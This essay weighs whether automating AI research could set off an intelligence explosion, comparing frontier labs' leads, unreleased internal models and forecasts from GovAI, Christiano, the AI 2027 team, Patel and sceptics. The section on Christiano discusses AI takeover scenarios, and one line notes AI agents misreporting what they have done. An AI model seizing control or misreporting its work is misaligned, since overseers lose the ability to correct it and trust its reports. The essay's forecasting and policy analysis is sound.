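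GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) warns that an explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, and the example shows how. But the example fits poorly with the narrow scenario, in which everyone else stays roughly where they were, because the follower has improved more than sixfold by the time the leader has improved 32-fold. The leader might still use its three months to shut the follower out permanently, though nobody knows how large an advantage that would take.

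The example also assumes that the time gap stays constant. The gap could shrink if the follower copies the leader, or grow if the leader's better AI speeds up only the leader's research.

### How close are the leading companies?

The leading developers are very close on public tests. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, just behind them.

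Epoch AI's scores from May were close for four developers' models: 159 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 157 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 155 for Meta's Muse Spark. About two months of progress separated the first from the last, and the margins of error overlapped. The order changes often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) described OpenAI's coding model rapidly closing the gap with Anthropic's, and corporate customers avoiding long commitments so that they could switch.

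Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Their lag shows roughly how far behind a project would be if it started with only freely available resources. Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points on the index. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months, or seven points.

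Other estimates depend on what researchers test:

- **Length of tasks.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on time horizons.
- **Cybersecurity.** Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag than Epoch AI's general one. The UK government's AI institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
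- **Visual reasoning.** The lag was about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists among its 2026 results.
- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of eight to ten months on those whose questions are secret, against four to six on public ones.

The last comparison suggests that public tests make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers can train for the tests. Even so, all these estimates are under a year, and the most recent is at the low end. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December.

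The three-to-ten-month lag of open-weight models is long compared with the takeoff in the narrow scenario, so a leading company could finish its takeoff before anybody relying on those models caught up. But the leading companies are only weeks apart, so a takeoff would have to be very quick for one of them to finish before the next began.

### The models nobody else can use

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart of Anthropic's models to compare the best model available to Anthropic's staff with the best one available to the public on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about five points on average, or roughly two months of progress at the 29 points a year that METR measured. A project using open-weight models would then be about six months behind Anthropic's own researchers,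 rather than four.

Some of these models will never come out. Anthropic's August risk report described one, Model 2, that was for internal use only. It was "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, the company's strongest model at the time, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

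By November the gap may have been larger. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

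Developers have already held private leads of several months. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside* points out that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. But an unreleased model can now help to build the next one.

For the narrow scenario, the important gap is between companies' best internal models, and outsiders can't measure it. If Anthropic and OpenAI each have internal models two months ahead of their public ones, then comparing the public models shows the real gap, but if only one of them does, it has a lead that no public test can detect. Mills's sources described strong unreleased models at both companies.

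### Would a company keep an AI researcher to itself?

In 2025, Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees to suppose that AI could greatly speed up AI research, and then asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them internal.

The paper gives two different counts. The abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. The results section reports that 20 participants answered clearly, of whom 10 (50%) expected internal use, 4 (20%) expected public release, and 6 gave answers that fit neither side. Even adding those six to the internal-use group would give only 16, not 17. The abstract's figure may include people who expected more secrecy in general, but the paper does not explain the difference. Ten out of 20 is the safer figure because the paper shows how it breaks down.

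The participants gave these reasons:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the system would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Scarce chips are worth more doing research than serving customers | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the system | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments would not let a company keep it | Release | 7 |
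| Some companies depend on sales or value openness | Release | 6 |
| Outside customers know their own fields better | Release | 4 |
| Secrets get out anyway | A short-lived lead | 3 |

One former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company that could get that return would rent out the chips only if customers offered a very high price.

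A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely secrecy is, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need growing sales to do it. A scientist at a frontier developer expected the American government to intervene, and said that "the FBI would raid them". The three people who doubted that secrets would last mentioned espionage, staff moving between companies, and other researchers making the same discovery independently.

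One doctoral student described how a company could have both revenue and secrecy. It could train a large model, never release it, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. A rival could use the same technique, called distillation, to copy a model that is on sale by collecting its answers and training on them.

Events since the interviews look most like this compromise. The companies sell very capable models and keep stronger ones back. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay before release to grow and each month of delay to represent more progress. Patel argues that releasing a model takes safety filters, legal work, and extra training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. A company that expects to reach superintelligence soon also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

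That prediction depends on investors continuing to fund a company that releases no new products. They might do so if they believe the company is close to superintelligence. If they doubt it, the founder's argument about revenue becomes much stronger, and the company has to sell the best model it can safely release.

### What spreads and what concentrates

Hanson expected small improvements to leak and spread until no team could stay far ahead, and recent models provide some support for this. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out. It scored within two points of GPT-5, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. Still, later developers seem to need much less compute to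 reach a given level.

But some stories of rapid copying are exaggerated. Fast Company Middle East reported in spring 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had released an "Opus-like" model, GLM-5, within a week of Anthropic's latest Opus. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored almost nine points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 and about the same as a Google model from eight months earlier. According to the article, nobody has suggested that GLM-5 borrowed from Opus.

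Secrecy blocks some ways of catching up better than others. Keeping a model internal prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it. Keeping methods secret also helps the leader, which is why Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's assessment. But secrecy doesn't stop another company from having the same idea, and the leading companies are working on similar designs with similar tools.

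A rival could close the gap in one step by stealing the leader's model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes unreleased models as "crown jewels" that adversaries badly want to steal. But the thief would get only the version that existed on the day of the theft, and would need a great many chips to use it as the leader does.

Compute is probably the strongest force for concentration, though more of it does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. But once AI does the research, compute also determines how many AI researchers a company can run. In the growth model, with λ at 0.6, a rival with identical software and a tenth of the chips would improve its software only a quarter as fast, so three months of the leader's progress would take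 it a year. The rival would then fall further behind in time as well as in capability.

Early automation could have a similar effect between companies with equal numbers of chips if one has AI that is better at research. METR's estimates are weak evidence of this, since Anthropic seems to have accelerated more than the field as a whole. But OpenAI was level with Anthropic on the index in October, so any such advantage had not produced a visible lead. The effect may be too weak so far, or OpenAI's own models may be helping it just as much.

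On present evidence, advances spread fast enough to keep several companies within weeks or a few months of one another. They spread through people and published products, so their speed depends on how long hiring, releases and training runs take. If progress became ten times as fast but a rival still took three months to learn and apply an idea, the leader would have moved well past that idea by the time the rival could use it.

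Regulation could preserve some of this spread. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before that use. This would limit private leads and give competitors a recent model to study, although Patel would let companies make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research.

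### A few large companies, or an unknown small team?

The older picture was of a lone project, such as Bostrom's "nine hackers in a basement", that would surprise the world because nobody was watching it. A race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is quite different.

Such a team is better placed now than when Bostrom wrote, in that it can start by downloading a model only months behind the best. But so can everyone else, and the team would have very little compute to run it on. With a thousandth of a large company's chips, it would need software a thousand times as efficient just to run an equally large AI workforce. That is ten doublings, the same improvement used earlier to illustrate an entire takeoff, and the team would have to achieve it while the company's own software was also improving.

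A team with few chips could pull far ahead only with an insight that the whole industry had missed, of the kind Yudkowsky thinks possible. The insight would have to bring large gains without needing large experiments to develop it, and the team would have to keep it secret while getting more chips.

A large company, by contrast, has the chips but would find it hard to hide its progress. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about models the public had never seen, so rivals and governments would probably hear that a company was pulling ahead, even if they did not learn how.

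## What do leading researchers now expect, and why do they disagree?

By late 2026, several well-known researchers thought that AI could take over most AI research within a few years and that progress might then become extremely fast. Nearly all of their forecasts start with AI that already does much of the research, so they differ from the narrow scenario even when they sound like it. Sceptics mostly doubt that AI will take over the research so soon, or that progress would accelerate so much afterwards.

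### Years of progress in "months or less"

The most prominent warning came on 28 September 2026, in GovAI's paper on automating AI research. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress "into months or less", and write that preliminary evidence suggests one could happen.

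Some news coverage made this sound more certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that the researchers said self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later noted that they consider one far from certain.

The paper's appendix gives an example that begins when AI has just taken over all AI research. It uses the growth model with two exponents, λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, and ignores any shortage of compute or data. The example sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. Software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, which is about its recent pace, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

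Most of the acceleration in this example comes late. Software improves by only about 55% in the first three months, while the equations reach infinity after about 19 months. The paper acknowledges that such models break down as they approach that point.

The timing also depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, even though some of them will duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.6 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, progress would take about 37 months to become ten times as fast. In two of the three research areas, the uncertainty range includes ratios below one, at which progress would slow down instead.

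But the example may start too slowly, because it leaves out the extra labour that full automation would add. The paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day, so OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The paper allows for this estimate being ten times too high or too low, and assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. If this labour shortened the first doubling to one month, roughly what Forethought expects, the equations would reach infinity in just over four months.

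A four-month explosion would be close to the speed of the narrow scenario, but it would not have a low starting point. The authors note that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it. They think its contribution is not yet large enough for an explosion but is probably getting close. By extending recent trends, they tentatively estimate that AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

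### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who had argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, gave a more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published in Forbes Australia, reports that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would have no more chance than one person fighting the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the odds of a takeover within three years are "something like a coin flip".

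This is a forecast of who will be in control, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. AI systems from several companies could gain that much power after years of steady improvement.

In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down, and put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano had changed his view partly because of METR's findings about Anthropic. He also cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

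His new forecast is compatible with his 2018 account of takeoff, in which he expected AI to speed up research gradually and then to progress very quickly once it had overtaken human researchers. In a one-year period starting in late 2026, AI would already be making a large contribution to research at the outset.

It fits less well with the economic test Christiano proposed in 2018, which counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, there would be no time for the slower doubling first. The takeoff would count as fast under this test, even though researchers inside the companies had watched AI take over their work step by step.

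### *AI 2027* and its revisions

Forecasts of a rapid takeoff in the late 2020s were already well known. In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027, and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year. Much of the build-up he expected has happened. Companies now use AI throughout their research, and OpenAI says it has built an automated research intern. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. Aschenbrenner expected a tenfold increase, but only after full automation, which has yet to happen.

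*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, turned a similar forecast into a month-by-month story. In it, the takeoff happens over the course of 2027, starting with AI that can already do all of a company's programming and ending with superintelligence.

The writers have since checked and revised their forecasts several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%.

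The April revision by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shows how much these dates depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when a company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the time horizon of AI systems was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as he had thought. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to reach this milestone from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

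In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. They acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough to replace software engineers, and they began to also use other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

The largest revision came in November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its previous rate. Less than three months earlier, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of such a speedup by November had been less than 4%.

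All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations of current trends gave dates for the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they adjusted it to match METR's estimate for November, and a later date when they also assumed the speed-up had been only 1.2 times in May. They called their analysis of where the earlier model had gone wrong "highly preliminary".

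Such a large revision based on one report is only as reliable as that report. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true speed-up, from all causes, were only 1.3 times, which would remove much of the reason for the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks many people reacted too late, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

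### Superintelligence by 2030

Patel also changed his mind in 2026. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote that he expected it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a lower standard than the vast superiority that Bostrom had in mind.

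Patel's main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems in high school competitions, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 they solved open research problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. He expects AI to improve in a similar way at AI research, because that field also has results that a computer can check.

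He argues that many advances in AI could have been made earlier than they were. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already published. If that is typical, AI systems that can draw on the whole literature and keep trying combinations could find many advances that people have missed.

The comparison with mathematics is better evidence for a fast transition than for a sudden one. AI took about three years to go from unreliable addition to solving famous open problems, and anyone following competition results could see the progress coming. The number of new results then rose abruptly, because an AI that can almost solve an open problem produces nothing publishable. AI research could have a similar threshold, but models below it already save researchers time.

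Readers questioned whether Patel's account matched ordinary work. One said he used AI every day in a real job and was "not seeing" anything like this. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He thinks an AI with such uneven abilities could still cause an intelligence explosion if AI research is one of its strengths, because the improvements it finds will make later systems better at everything else.

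Much of the argument depends on that last step, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate condition. Patel's best evidence is that broad improvement has happened before. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the models turned out to be useful in many other areas. But human researchers were still choosing what to build next, so this does not settle what would happen without them.

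Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about six years apart, so progress would be about six times as fast on average. Three months at that pace would bring a year and a half of ordinary progress, which is dramatic but much less than the narrow scenario requires.

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade, and their forecast does not depend on a software explosion. A reader could therefore reject every calculation about self-improving software and still agree with them that the 2030s might be extraordinarily disruptive.

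### The sceptics

The best-known sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They do not rule out recursive self-improvement, but they point out that developers already use AI to build AI, and they expect this automation to increase gradually rather than begin at a single decisive moment.

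AI research tools have improved gradually since then, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Their argument about slow adoption applies less to AI companies, which can start using a new model on the day it finishes training. A few companies' research could accelerate while the rest of the economy took decades to adopt AI. GovAI's paper cites Narayanan and Kapoor's work on the reliability of AI agents as part of its evidence that AI systems still fail at some tasks and misreport what they have done.

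*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises several other critics who doubt that AI's contribution to research will set off an explosion. Naam argues that the feedback loop is still far too weak. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but each further gain has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

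Rising costs are a problem for the optimists, but in the growth model an explosion can still happen even if ideas get harder to find. Garicano and Imas's finding must therefore be about the size of the effect, which nobody has measured well.

Smith now doubts that people worried about AI safety should concentrate on the explosion. There is a good case for this, since Christiano's definition of a takeover sets no minimum speed, and people could use AI for cyberattacks or to design dangerous viruses even without a feedback loop. An explosion would mainly reduce the time available to deal with such dangers. But that makes the question hard to set aside, because a safeguard that takes five years to build would come too late if the danger arrived in one.

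Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. At Anthropic, for example, people still set research goals, judge unclear results and pay for the chips. Arguably, the company is improving itself, with AI as an increasingly important part of it. On that description, the process looks more like an unusually productive business than a machine rewriting its own mind, at least while people are still needed.

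Some researchers fall between the two camps. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, but he can't rule it out within nine months. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, yet Patel reports that in a debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. By contrast, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, as Reed reports.

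The table compares the main positions. None of them includes a single project leaping ahead from a low starting point.

| Who | What they expect | When the fastest progress would begin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's authors | Years of AI progress in months or less | After AI has taken over AI research | A serious possibility |
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | From the level of late 2026, with AI already speeding up research | About a third, without a slowdown |
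| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028 | After AI can replace the best human researchers | 35–65%, without a slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | After AI matches the best AI researchers | More likely than not |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | Not specified | About 20% |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress in a decade | Once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers | Expected |
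| Narayanan and Kapoor | Economic transformation over decades | No distinct fast phase | Expected |

### One name for several claims

People disagree partly because they mean different things by an intelligence explosion. Smith describes AI becoming "godlike nearly instantaneously" after it crosses a threshold, and says that almost every discussion he hears about AI safety centres on such an event. In the calculation by Hinton, Pachocki and their co-authors, progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, even after AI has taken over all the research. A critic can give good reasons to doubt an instant explosion without answering their argument. Hinton and his co-authors also acknowledge that they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

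Forecast dates are hard to compare for the same reason. Mowshowitz lists several events people may be predicting, including AI taking over AI research, AI affecting the physical world, and the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart. If an AI system replaced all the human researchers it worked with in 2027, that would confirm one of Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that most of the economy changes slowly.

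A median can also make two people seem further apart than they are. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, a gap of 13 years. But Kokotajlo puts the probability of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Patel found they agreed much more than he had expected, and both thought the chance was high enough that society needed a serious plan.

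### What counts as evidence?

People who agree on the definitions can still interpret the same facts differently. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

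Test results rarely settle this disagreement. Those who expect fast progress point out that AI can complete longer tasks every few months, while sceptics point to what it still can't do. In Smith's summary, Naam uses OpenAI's own data to argue that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and the writer Theo Jaffee uses it to argue that AI has not fully automated even the smaller tasks. Both sides describe the results accurately, but one expects the remaining failures to disappear as quickly as earlier ones did, and the other expects them to be the hardest to overcome. AI's weak results on problems it has to define for itself give the second view some support, though AI has already overcome many earlier failures.

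People also disagree because Anthropic kept much of METR's best evidence from the public. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless treated METR's estimate as the most important reason to bring their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz wonders why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies were already reporting. Salvaggio sees the missing evidence as a reason for doubt, and Smith says that deciding how much of the report to believe takes a lot of guesswork.

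None of these responses is unreasonable. METR's staff are better placed than outsiders to judge whether Anthropic's research has sped up. But a year of confidential data from one company can't show whether the acceleration will continue once people are no longer involved in the research, so inside access helps much less with longer-range forecasts.

### Who gains from the forecast?

Salvaggio points out that METR's report came out two weeks before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, with a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors will pay more for a company if they believe its AI is about to start producing ever better AI. Salvaggio also describes METR as close to the industry and says Anthropic commissioned the report, although METR takes no payment for such work.

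Financial interest is a good reason to check companies' claims, but it explains only some of the warnings. At least five of the GovAI paper's 22 authors have ties to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, while most of the others work at universities and independent research groups. The paper also recommends that governments consider outside supervision of the companies and limits on how quickly AI capabilities may grow. Christiano went further. Constantin reports that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. A board member trying to raise OpenAI's value would be unlikely to say this.

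Writers and researchers outside the companies also have interests. The *AI 2027* team built much of its reputation on a scenario with a year in the title, and a well-known sceptic may find it awkward to start predicting faster progress. These interests are weaker evidence of whose forecasts to trust than a record of past forecasts. The *AI 2027* team has an advantage there because it published specific predictions, graded them, and admitted both when progress was slower than in its story and when it was faster than in its model.

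### Who has to prove what?

People who agree about the evidence may still disagree about which side needs more of it. Thorstad, for example, wants very strong evidence from anyone who predicts a long period of accelerating growth. GovAI's paper describes its evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still calls for governments to prepare urgently.

These positions are compatible, because Thorstad is asking what people should believe, while the paper is mainly about what governments should be ready for. A 10% chance of an explosion would still make one unlikely, but it would be an excellent reason to make companies report how much of their research AI is doing, since reporting costs little and governments would have no time to set it up once progress had accelerated.

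A long halt to AI development would need stronger evidence than a reporting rule does, because it would delay medical treatments and other benefits. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later date. Ord reaches a similar conclusion, though his median forecast is eleven years later. In Wiblin's summary, Ord says that broad uncertainty does not let people pick the most convenient date, and that governments should guard against AI arriving early while starting on treaties and institutions that may take many years.
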